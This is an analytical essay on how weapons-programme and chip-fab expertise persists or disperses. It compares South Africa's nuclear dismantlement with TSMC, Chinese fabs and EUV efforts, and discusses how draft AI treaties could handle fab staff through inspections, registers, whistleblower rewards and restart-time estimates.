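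The South African workforce was small, growing from about 70 in the early 1980s to about 230 in 1989, and only half of those worked directly on nuclear explosives or weapons. After President F. W. de Klerk halted the programme that September, most of the staff stayed for about two years to dismantle the bombs and equipment. Hecker later proposed similar work for staff at Yongbyon, where he thought dismantlement and clean-up could employ people for a decade.

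Next, South Africa tried to keep the team together in civilian work. Armscor's weapons plant, by then called Advena, became a commercial business in 1992. *A curious conversion*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered whether Advena's products might help another country's weapons programme and recommended monitoring what Advena sold. The business failed, and the plant closed in 1993. The remaining staff moved to the state arms manufacturer, Denel, or lost their jobs.

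The danger of the second outcome soon became clear. In March 1994, 16 former staff threatened to reveal secrets "to the highest bidder" unless they received better severance terms, and Armscor obtained a court order to silence them. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *South Africa* (1994), an American telegram based partly on press reports, adds that they threatened to name foreign suppliers and repeatedly claimed that they would build bombs for anyone who guaranteed their salaries. It says they had worked at the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had cut its staff from 8,200 to 2,900, but Armscor's court case suggests that they had worked for Armscor.

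The threat may have been mainly a bargaining tactic, and no sale by any of the 16 has come to light. The known South African links to Khan's network ran through suppliers. In 2004 police arrested two foreign residents accused of trying to obtain centrifuge equipment for Libya. Both had long been associated with an engineering firm that, according to a state witness, had imported equipment for South Africa's own nuclear programme. Sanctions on listed scientists or jobs for weapons designers would not have covered either of them.

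The University of Pretoria later surveyed former staff about what had happened to them. The way people left made a great difference.

| How they left | Share who were "very dissatisfied" |
|---|---|
| Laid off | 71% |
| Transferred to another job in the organisation | 8% |
| Resigned | 6% |

Money probably explains much of this. Of those who joined another firm, 78% earned at least as much as before, while 84% of those who became unemployed, retired or started their own businesses earned less. Dissatisfaction is only a rough guide to the risk that someone will sell secrets, and anyone who had sold them would be unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire. Still, the figures support the idea that a state can break up a weapons team without creating many angry former employees, since staff who move to other jobs leave the programme just as laid-off staff do.

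South Africa's ability to restart is harder to judge, because it has never tried. In Ritchie's terms, the skills and the institution are in strong decline. The plant closed over thirty years ago, and an engineer who was 35 when the programme stopped is now 72. The state also destroyed most of the programme's records. According to South African History Online, this made it harder for IAEA inspectors to work out how much fissile material the country had produced. Destroying explicit knowledge therefore makes both a restart and verification harder.

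The material has lasted better than the workforce. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each of the six bombs contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 300 to 360 kilograms in total. South Africa still holds highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards. If it broke those safeguards, it might be able to skip enrichment, often the slowest part of a bomb programme. Its bombs were also simple gun-type designs, so a new team could probably repeat the work sooner than one would expect given that the old team has scattered.

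The most important obstacle may have been political. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, changed its system of government and built a reputation as a country that had disarmed. These changes belong to the part of Ritchie's theory that deals with shared beliefs, and no programme for weapons scientists can produce them. Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the Course*, finds that South African policymakers understand irreversibility narrowly, as keeping fissile material out of military use and under safeguards. She argues that the country would give up its highly enriched uranium and its right to enrich only if the nuclear-armed states made similar moves.

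## What chip-factory engineers know that manuals do not

South Africa built six nuclear bombs with a workforce that peaked at about 230. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Only one of its factories there has reached volume production. A chip factory, or fab, spreads its know-how over many more people than a small weapons programme does, and some of them work for other companies. But a fab's machine settings and software also hold much more of what its staff have learned.

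### From wafer to chip

A wafer is a polished disc of silicon, usually 30 centimetres across. One machine covers it with a thin film, and another adds a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating. Developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the uncovered film. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, building the transistors first and then the wiring above them. Testers check each chip, and a packaging plant cuts up the wafer and connects the working chips to their supports.

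An advanced chip spends about three months in the fab and goes through roughly 1,000 steps, so small risks at each step add up. If each step spoils one wafer in 1,000, about 37% of wafers survive the whole process (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If each spoils one in 10,000, about 90% survive.

The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can do some of the same work by exposing a layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

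### Who holds which know-how

Scientists and engineers make up 39% of the US chip fabrication workforce, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). They design the manufacturing steps and diagnose problems, while technicians and operators run and maintain the line.

| Role | What they know | What the records hold |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | How to tune one kind of step, such as etching | The settings, but often not the reasons for them |
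| Process integration engineer | How a change in one step affects the others | The approved sequence and the results of past experiments |
| Yield engineer | Which faults leave which patterns of dead chips | Inspection images, test results and reports on solved problems |
| Equipment technician | How a particular machine behaves before it fails | Maintenance logs and sensor data |
| Toolmaker's field engineer | How the machine works inside, and what has failed at other fabs | Manuals and diagnostic software that belong to the toolmaker |

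Process integration is the hardest of these jobs to replace with documents, because an engineer has to foresee how hundreds of steps will interact. A slightly thicker film may pass every check where it is deposited but cause a short circuit fifty steps later. A fab's owner can keep its own staff on the payroll through a shutdown, but not the field engineers, who work for ASML or another toolmaker.

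Newcomers can learn most of these jobs in less than the five to ten years it took to learn nuclear warhead design. Companies told the US Commerce Department in 2023 that engineers without chip experience typically need one to two years of extra training. Some technicians start after an 11-week course, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC's People‑First Strategy Is Reshaping Arizona's Talent Landscape*. These figures assume that newcomers can learn from experienced colleagues, which would be impossible in a fab where everybody was new. CleanTechnica's *China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race* ranks integration and yield work as the top skills and argues that nobody can train a yield engineer in six months, but this is the commentator's judgement and isn't based on training data.

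### How engineers trace a fault

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In *YED*, a job notice for a yield engineer in Arizona, TSMC seeks someone who can find the sources of defects, design experiments and interpret complex data with the process and integration teams. An engineer in that job also needs judgement.

Suppose tests find a ring of dead chips near the edge of the wafers in three batches. The yield engineer first checks which machines handled all three. If the fab has five identical machines for each step, the chance that three batches went through the same one at a given step is (1/5)², or 4%. Over 1,000 steps, about 40 machines would match by luck alone, so this check can't single out the one that caused the defect.

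With six bad batches, the chance of a coincidental match at any one step drops to (1/5)⁵, or about 0.03%, so probably only the real cause would remain. But the fab would have to ruin three more batches to get that evidence. An engineer who has seen a similar ring before may suspect a worn part in an etching chamber and look there first.

Next, a colleague cuts through a dead chip and examines it under an electron microscope. If residue is blocking a connection, the process engineer can try a longer etch on half of a batch and leave the other half unchanged. A wrong guess can waste weeks, because the wafers may take that long to reach the final test. A longer etch might also thin a layer that a later step needs, so the integration engineer has to decide whether to accept that risk.

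Once the team has solved the problem, it can write down the cause and the remedy, just as Iran's centrifuge engineers could write down "wear gloves". The knowledge that stays unwritten is mostly the ability to narrow down the cause of a new fault. A restart would produce many such faults at once, because machines drift and seals age while a line is idle.

Some faults start outside the fab. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, describe an outage at a gas plant that the supplier Linde runs for TSMC in Arizona. Impure gas reached the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. As with Fogbank, an established process depended on the purity of a supplier's product, although here the impurity was unwanted.

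### Why large AI chips need so few defects

The simplest yield formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a chip. A chip of area *A*, on a wafer with *D* defects per square centimetre, then collects *A* × *D* defects on average. The chance that it collects none is

*Y* = exp( −*A* × *D* )

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has an area of 8.14 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, its yield would be exp(−0.814), or about 44%. At 0.5 defects, it would be exp(−4.07), or less than 2%. The defect figures here and in the table are illustrative, since chipmakers rarely publish theirs.

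| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8.14 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.7% |

About 60 of the larger chips fit on a wafer, so the fab would get 26 or 27 working chips from each wafer at the lowest defect density and only one at the highest. A maker of small phone chips would lose about a third of its output from the same lapse.

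Real yields of large chips are usually better than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips clean, and designers include spare circuits. The H100 has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so a chip with a few bad blocks can still be sold. Even so, the yield of large AI chips depends much more than that of small chips on how well staff control defects. A restarted fab could sell phone chips for months before it made many AI chips.

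### Learning within and between fabs

Researchers who study chipmaking agree that experience raises output, but they disagree about where that experience is stored. In a 1994 paper, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Each doubling of a firm's total output cut its costs by about 20%. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one. Experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of the seven cases. Irwin and Klenow used data on shipments and prices, so they could not tell whether the learning was in people, documents or machines.

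In a 1998 study of fabs, Nile Hatch and David Mowery found that early gains in yield depended on how much effort engineers put into solving problems, not just on how many wafers the fab made. When a fab introduced a new process, yields on its existing processes improved more slowly because the new one took engineers away from them. This suggests that a shortage of experienced engineers would hurt a restart most in the first months, when there are the most problems to solve.

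Hatch and Jeffrey Dyer reported in 2004 that chipmakers with high staff turnover performed significantly worse than their rivals. They also found that hiring people with experience at other chip companies slowed learning. Newcomers may bring habits that suited different machines. If so, a fab that lost its team could not fully make up for the loss by recruiting veterans from elsewhere.

Intel's "Copy Exactly" method is the best evidence on the other side. In the 1980s, Intel's factories had some freedom to choose equipment and adjust settings when they took over a process from the development fab, and yields usually dipped after the transfer. Under Copy Exactly, the new fab copies everything that might affect the process, down to the length of the pipes, unless that is impossible or a change offers an overwhelming advantage. Engineers match the inputs of each machine first, then the results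 of each step and finally the finished chips. When one fab finds an improvement, the others adopt it. Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, reported in 1998 that fabs using the method matched the original fab's yields from the start.

The staff of the new fab can copy the length of a pipe without knowing the reason for it, so the method can transfer knowledge that nobody has put into words. This is evidence against premise 1, that a restart needs skills that records do not convey. But Intel also sent people from the new fabs to work at the development fab, and they could compare their wafers with those of a plant that was still running. If every fab using a process had closed, a restart team could compare its wafers only with old measurements.

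### TSMC's Taiwanese staff in Arizona

In 1996, TSMC decided to build its first American fab, in Washington state. Patel and colleagues report that the company needed four years to stabilise it, and that profit margins there stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan on the same products.

TSMC sent people as well as documents to its Arizona fab. When volume production began at the end of 2024, about half of the roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, according to a New York Times report quoted by 9to5Mac. By May 2025 the staff had grown to 3,000 and more than half were American hires, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025). Most of the Taiwanese were there temporarily to train new employees. Their share of the staff had fallen, but their number may well have risen, from about 1,100 to as many as 1,500. Some training also took place in Taiwan, where Jefferson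 Patz, one of TSMC's first Arizona hires, spent more than a year learning before the fab opened.

In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons to treat this comparison with caution. First, TSMC had already optimised the 4-nanometre process, which it had been running in Taiwan for more than two years. Second, most of the early Arizona chips measured about one square centimetre, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia chips of nearly eight. By the yield formula, a fab with twice as many defects could still have the higher yield if its chips were that much smaller.

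Later statements are more modest. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that key measures in Arizona were approaching Taiwan's level, according to Wang and Kuo in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands*. The City of Phoenix, writing about the expansion TSMC announced that July, calls the yields "comparable". Wei and the city both have an interest in presenting the project as a success, and neither gives a percentage. A gap in yield matters more now that Arizona also makes large AI chips, the first of which Saleem (2026) reported in July in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. If two fabs yield 90% and 86% on a chip of one square centimetre, the formula gives yields of 42% and 29% on a chip the size of the H100.

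TSMC's Arizona plant still depends on Taiwan for each new process. In December 2025 TSMC was sending its Arizona engineers to Taiwan in batches to learn 3- and 2-nanometre production, according to Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (2025). In May 2026 Pan and Huang reported that the company was struggling to get visas for the people it wanted to bring to America.

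Getting a new fab into production has been slow even with experienced staff. Builders finished the structure of TSMC's second Arizona fab in 2025, but the company expects volume production only in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In between, engineers must install the equipment and get the line to produce usable chips consistently, and customers must approve their own designs on it. A fab that had lost its machines would face much the same wait even if it kept its old team.

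TSMC has therefore shown that a company can move its know-how overseas if it sends more than a thousand people and the original fabs keep running. TSMC never tried without that support, so we can't tell from its experience how much slower the start would have been.

### Taking American staff out of Chinese fabs

In October 2022 the United States tried removing skilled people from China's advanced chip factories. The Commerce Department barred "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies, from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence. The rule applied to factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, and to comparably advanced memory, including flash chips with 128 or more layers. It covered servicing machines as well as supplying them.

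In response, American toolmakers immediately pulled their engineers out of Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some of them would have had to give up either their job or their American citizenship.

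In 2023 the department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. These companies still needed licences for controlled equipment, but the rule on people now applied mainly to Americans employed by Chinese firms.

The withdrawal did not stop advanced production for long. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose 7-nanometre processor came from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. By early 2025 TechInsights analysts had found YMTC flash chips with about 270 active layers, far above the rule's threshold. Both companies had bought foreign machines before the controls and had large Chinese engineering teams. They might have progressed faster with American help, but as with the strikes on Iran, no one can isolate the effect of the withdrawal, because the same rules also cut off equipment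 and parts.

### Hiring engineers from abroad

China had been recruiting foreign chip engineers long before the rule. In 2019 Taiwan's Business Weekly estimated that more than 3,000 had moved from Taiwan to mainland companies. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, became joint chief executive of SMIC in 2017, and about two years later the company was producing 14-nanometre chips. Liang had earlier worked for Samsung, and Taiwanese courts had found that he put TSMC's trade secrets at risk there. His career suggests that one person who knows how to organise process development can be very valuable. But SMIC already had fabs and thousands of engineers, and could still buy most foreign machines.

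Experienced staff could not make up for missing funds and an unfinished factory at Hongxin (HSMC), a start-up in Wuhan. The company hired a former head of research at TSMC as its chief executive. In 2020 Nikkei reported that HSMC and another new company had together recruited more than 100 TSMC veterans. HSMC ran out of money, the local government took it over, and it shut down in 2021 without producing a chip.

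### Former ASML staff and China's EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV chipmaking machine in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. To recruit specialists based abroad, China had offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Retired Chinese-born engineers were prime targets because they knew sensitive technology and faced fewer professional constraints. Some received identity cards in false names.

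People close to the project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. These sources are anonymous and may be proud of the work, but their account fits the history of centrifuges, where experts such as Gernot Zippe and A. Q. Khan carried know-how between countries.

The laboratory is also trying to record this know-how. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and they receive a bonus when they succeed. The recordings could show a successor the order of assembly and some of the mistakes to avoid, but not how tightly someone turned a screw.

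The engineers could not bring the optics with them. Carl Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, and each takes months to produce. Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged behind those machines mainly because it lacked comparable optics. They said the government wanted working chips from it by 2028 but that 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and commercially available chips followed 18 years later. China should be faster because it knows the technology works and has people who have built it.

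By late 2026, no Chinese EUV machine was publicly known to have made a chip. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had not yet made any. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made, and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) found that the light source's reported performance was far below commercial needs, and quoted Korean specialists who saw the announcement partly as political signalling. Korean experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Their doubt is compatible with the 2030 target, since a prototype can print a few chips years before a fab can rely on it.

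China has gone further with older technology. In July it began mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). James puts Chinese production at only five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

A finished EUV machine might help less than one would expect. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one had reached China. ASML denied this, and no public evidence supports the suspicion. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that engineers could learn about components and some design choices from such a machine, but would not gain ASML's experience of making the whole system work, its relationships with suppliers or its ability to maintain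 the machines. Former ASML staff could supply some of the experience and maintenance ability, so a machine and former staff would be more useful together than separately.

### Four comparisons with nuclear know-how

| | Nuclear programmes | Advanced chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About 230 in South Africa, a few thousand in North Korea | More than 83,000 at TSMC, 87% of them in Taiwan |
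| Dependence on suppliers | States made much of their own equipment, though both North Korea and Iran needed some foreign materials | One company sells EUV machines, and another makes their mirrors |
| Speed of obsolescence | Old reactor and centrifuge designs still work | A new process every two to three years, with older ones staying in use |
| Record in tools and software | Operating logs, drawings and some machine settings | Recipes, sensor data and inspection images for almost every step |

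A large workforce is harder to lose than a small one. Israel could hope to kill every Iranian expert in a small speciality, but a chipmaker with thousands of engineers has several people for most jobs, so losing a few would rarely stop a fab. Scattering the whole team would take more effort, and its members could find each other again through an open labour market.

Fabs are most vulnerable in their reliance on suppliers' skill. The closest nuclear parallel is North Korea's unfinished 50-megawatt reactor, which was also held up by outside factories. A fab depends on many outside factories, most of them abroad. Even TSMC, which has moved engineers to Arizona, has not moved its supply base with them. Patel and colleagues note that most of its raw material suppliers have yet to open facilities there.

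Chip know-how goes out of date more slowly than the pace of new products suggests. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and at 5 nanometres in 2020. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), those two generations still brought in 44% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The company is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, so much of what the tools' maintenance technicians know remains useful. Know-how becomes obsolete only when someone develops a better process, so existing skills would stay relevant for longer if work on new processes stopped everywhere.

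Fabs have an advantage in a restart because their computers record far more than Yongbyon's operators did in their detailed logs. A new team could use those records to load the right settings on the first day. The records would help less if a machine no longer responded to those settings as it used to, and the toolmaker might hold the diagnostic software.

### Where the analogy fails

A badly run plant can still make the few kilograms of plutonium a state needs for a bomb, whereas AI developers need chips by the hundred thousand. Even so, a fab with an inexperienced crew is not necessarily harmless. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips. At a yield of 44%, it makes about 265,000 working chips a month. An inexperienced crew with a yield of 1.7% would make about 10,000, and each working chip would take roughly 26 times as many wafers. That expense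 would bankrupt a company, but a government might pay it and have over 100,000 chips within a year.

The second difference is that North Korea and Iran restarted their programmes against the wishes of most other governments. A country with an advanced fab could not easily do the same, because its EUV machines need parts and service from ASML. China is trying to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. For everyone else, a restart would depend partly on engineers who live in another country and answer to another government.

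The third is that nuclear specialists often had no lawful way to practise once a facility closed. When Ri Hong Sop's researchers lost their fuel, they also lost much of their skill. Chip engineers can keep practising on products that no one wants to ban. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes Nvidia's AI chips and, according to GeekRadar, more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. If it stopped making the AI chips but kept making Apple's, its staff would still run much the same process every day.

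## How an AI agreement could keep or disperse chip engineers

The published proposals for an AI agreement regulate chips, machines and AI research in detail but have little on the people who run fabs.

### What the draft treaties cover

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban the largest AI training runs and create an agency to inspect data centres and chip production.

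Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared data centre. A fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until monitoring was possible. Members could trade other advanced chips, and the machines for making them, without restriction. Before a member bought machines for making AI chips, the agency would assess the risk that the buyer would divert them or leave the treaty. The draft leaves the exact definitions to an annex, which would be hard to write because the same EUV machine can print both AI chips and other advanced chips.

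The notes on this article in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain that machines get stricter treatment than chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. The worst case would be a country that joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew, so Article XV requires 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking machines, or disable them permanently under supervision. Article XV does not mention the engineers, who would presumably stay in the country.

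Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a fuller version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would put the United States and China in charge and add a power to cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no member builds up spare capacity for a quick breakout. The researchers also consider decommissioning all AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they doubt the extra time is worth giving up the benefits of existing AI. They do not say whether the decade assumes that experienced engineers are still available.

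Both drafts would let inspectors interview people who had worked on restricted research and track their jobs. Since restricted research includes advances in making AI chips, this would cover the engineers who develop new processes at TSMC or Intel, but probably not the technicians and yield engineers who run existing ones. Scher and colleagues write that states could extend the monitoring to chip engineers in general, but that monitoring companies would be cheaper, because a small rogue group could hardly build its own fab. They count about 900,000 employees at ten leading hardware companies and think only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. They mention tacit knowledge once, in a list of preparatory steps, where they recommend international controls to keep it from "groups of concern".

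*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists tracking fabrication experts as a possible measure. It estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, and that a country would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art chip production without them. But it does not specify how to track them.

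*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Three include fab inspections, two include production caps and two include monitoring of researchers' employment. No category in the comparison concerns the people who run or service fabs. Neither draft treaty has a clause on what happens to a fab's staff if a line closes, or on whether foreign service engineers must leave a state that withdraws.

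### Four ways to treat the staff

Negotiators could fill this gap with one or more of four options. In the table, "N" marks an effect inferred from the nuclear cases. The other effects follow from how fabs work or from the proposals.

| Option | Restart after withdrawal | Risk that staff join a secret fab | Verification | Cost to workers and chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs keep running on permitted chips | Fast, because teams stay in practice (N) | Low, because staff have steady jobs (N) | Inspectors must check what each fab makes | Low |
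| Advanced lines close and staff move to other work | Slower if teams break up (N) | Higher if people lose pay or status (N) | Easy for the building, hard for the people | High |
| Toolmakers' engineers leave if the state withdraws | Slower as machines fail | Little change at first, but the state may train its own specialists (N) | Easy, since toolmakers know where their staff are | Nothing until withdrawal, then high |
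| Key staff are registered, interviewed and protected as whistleblowers | Almost no change | Lower | Better, if people dare to talk (N) | Loss of privacy, and danger if the register leaks (N) |

### Fabs that keep running

Both draft treaties are closest to the option of letting fabs run. Inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their matrix-multiplication circuits and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips. To keep two inspectors on duty around the clock, an agency would need about ten people per fab, or 200 in all. Many of them would work in Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United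 States, and suggest a similar one for chips.

A team that made phone chips during the agreement could return to AI chips quickly. It would need new masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and might have to relearn how to keep defects low enough for very large chips. The nearest precedent is Iran's centrifuge operators, who stayed in practice through work the JCPOA permitted and expanded enrichment within days of an order.

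Negotiators could slow such a restart without disrupting the fab's own team by closing or capping the other stages of production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make HBM and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. If those plants stopped work on AI products, their staff would lose practice while the fab's staff kept theirs. The JCPOA had a similar effect on the workers who made Iran's older centrifuges. A state that left the AI agreement would then have good processors but nobody with recent experience of turning them into finished AI chips.

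### Closing the advanced lines

If monitoring failed, governments could ban all new AI chips, an option discussed in the book's notes. Inspectors would still have to confirm that each fab had closed or was making only other products. A closed line is easy to check because it uses no wafers and little gas or power. But closing it would also stop production of any phone and computer chips made on the same machines.

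The staff would then need other work. Under an agreement, they could be placed in good jobs at different companies, for example in fabs that make older chips or power electronics. This would break up the teams without tempting specialists to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow science centre as a precedent for supporting researchers, but they do not propose a similar programme for fab staff.

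Paying 3,000 key engineers $150,000 a year each would cost governments $450 million a year. In under three years, the total would exceed the $1.2 billion that the United States spent over 17 years on weapons experts from the former Soviet states. Paying all 900,000 employees of the ten hardware companies at that rate would cost about $135 billion a year, so a programme would have to select people. Educational records would be a poor guide, because Karsten and Koslosky report that the bottleneck in production-line jobs is often competence in the specific job and not formal education alone.

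The length of the agreement would also affect how many engineers stayed in or near chipmaking. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming AI development. A known end date would give chipmakers a reason to keep their best engineers on the payroll. Both draft treaties are of unlimited duration, which would encourage companies to let those engineers go. Governments may find a fixed term easier to accept, but it would probably leave them with more teams that could restart production early.

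### Withdrawing the toolmakers' engineers

Under both drafts, a state that withdraws becomes a non-member, and members would normally refuse to sell it machines for making AI chips. The clause covers the sale and transfer of equipment but does not mention repair visits, and it is unclear whether spare parts and diagnostic software count as equipment. Negotiators could add all three, using the American rule of October 2022 as a model.

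Timing the visiting engineers' departure would be difficult. A state that has given 12 months' notice could spend the year stockpiling parts and having its technicians watch the engineers at work. But if the engineers left on the first day, the people best qualified to dismantle the machines would be gone when Article XV required dismantling. A sensible rule might stop deliveries of parts at once and let engineers stay only to disable or remove equipment.

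This option would have the most effect on a state with good engineers but few toolmakers of its own. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says China has some of the world's best AI engineers, but chipmaking equipment too weak to produce frontier AI chips at the scale and yield it wants. The committee favours tighter export controls, and skill in AI is not the same as skill in running a fab, but its description fits China's difficulties with EUV. The nuclear cases suggest a drawback to this option. North Korea learned to make centrifuge parts that it could no longer buy, so a state that expected to lose its toolmakers would have a reason to train replacements early.

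The strength of the threat also depends on which country leaves the agreement. If the United States left, American toolmakers would keep supporting American fabs, and the Dutch government would have to decide whether ASML should stop. Against the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement, the threat would work well only if the other toolmaking countries stayed in and were prepared to cut off support.

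### Registers, interviews and whistleblowers

A register of key engineers would hardly change the restart time, since those people could go back to work the day after their state withdrew from the agreement. It would mainly help inspectors detect secret fabs. If 40 lithography specialists left their jobs within a few months and none appeared at another known company, inspectors would have a reason to ask where they had gone.

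*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research, and several would suit fabs. Inspectors could interview staff while an official from the home country watched for misconduct. Companies could submit statements from several independent employees that no banned work was under way. Fabs have access to the designs they manufacture, so they could help inspectors check that chips were not advancing in forbidden ways. Scher also suggests rewarding informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that such rewards could tempt employees to make false allegations against their employers.

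The draft treaties would also protect informants from dismissal and prosecution, override their confidentiality agreements and offer asylum to their families. A secret fab would need a large staff, which makes a leak likelier. If each of 1,000 employees had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of reporting the fab in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and over five years it would exceed 99%. In a country where informants and their relatives disappear, the individual chance might be one in 100,000, and the five-year figure would be about 5%. North Korea installed 2,000 centrifuges before outsiders saw them, which suggests that the lower figure is realistic for some states.

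Registration could also put the engineers at risk. Israel's planners chose which Iranian scientists to kill from a list of roughly 100. A leaked register of a chip industry's essential engineers would help an attacker in the same way, and would help any government that wanted to recruit them. Inspectors could reduce the danger by leaving names with the companies and asking only for headcounts and reports of unexplained departures, but they would then depend on the companies' honesty.

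### A state that leaves after five years

Suppose a state with one advanced fab stops making AI chips under an agreement but keeps the line intact and idle, then withdraws after five years and refuses to give up its machines. The old team might have spent those years making older chips nearby and looking after the idle machines. Or it might have scattered to different industries while a small crew kept the building clean and dry.

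The restart time has three parts that follow one another:

*T* = max( machines ready, team ready ) + first wafers + corrections

Repairs and hiring run in parallel. The first wafers then take about three months to pass through the fab. After that, the engineers find and correct the worst faults and run more wafers, with each round taking about three months. The table assumes that a practised team needs two rounds and a new team needs five, that hiring and training a new team takes a year, and that preparing the machines takes six months with the toolmakers' help and three years without it. All these figures are invented except the three months a wafer takes to pass through the fab.

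| Team | Toolmakers | Machines ready | Team ready | First wafers | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept on older chips | Still helping | 6 months | at once | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| Dispersed | Still helping | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| Kept on older chips | Gone | 36 months | at once | 3 months | 6 months | 45 months |
| Dispersed | Gone | 36 months | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 54 months |

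If the toolmakers are still helping, dispersing the team doubles the restart time, adding 15 months. Once they have gone, it adds only nine months, because the state can train a new team while it waits for the machines. Lost experience still causes some delay, because the corrections come after the machines are ready.

Losing the toolmakers has the larger effect here only because of the assumed three years. If the state had stockpiled enough parts to prepare the machines in 12 months, the practised team would need 21 months and the new team 30. Dispersal would then add nine months, while losing the toolmakers would add six months for the practised team and nothing for the new team. So a negotiator would want to know how long a fab's machines can run on stored parts before deciding how much to spend on dispersing its staff.

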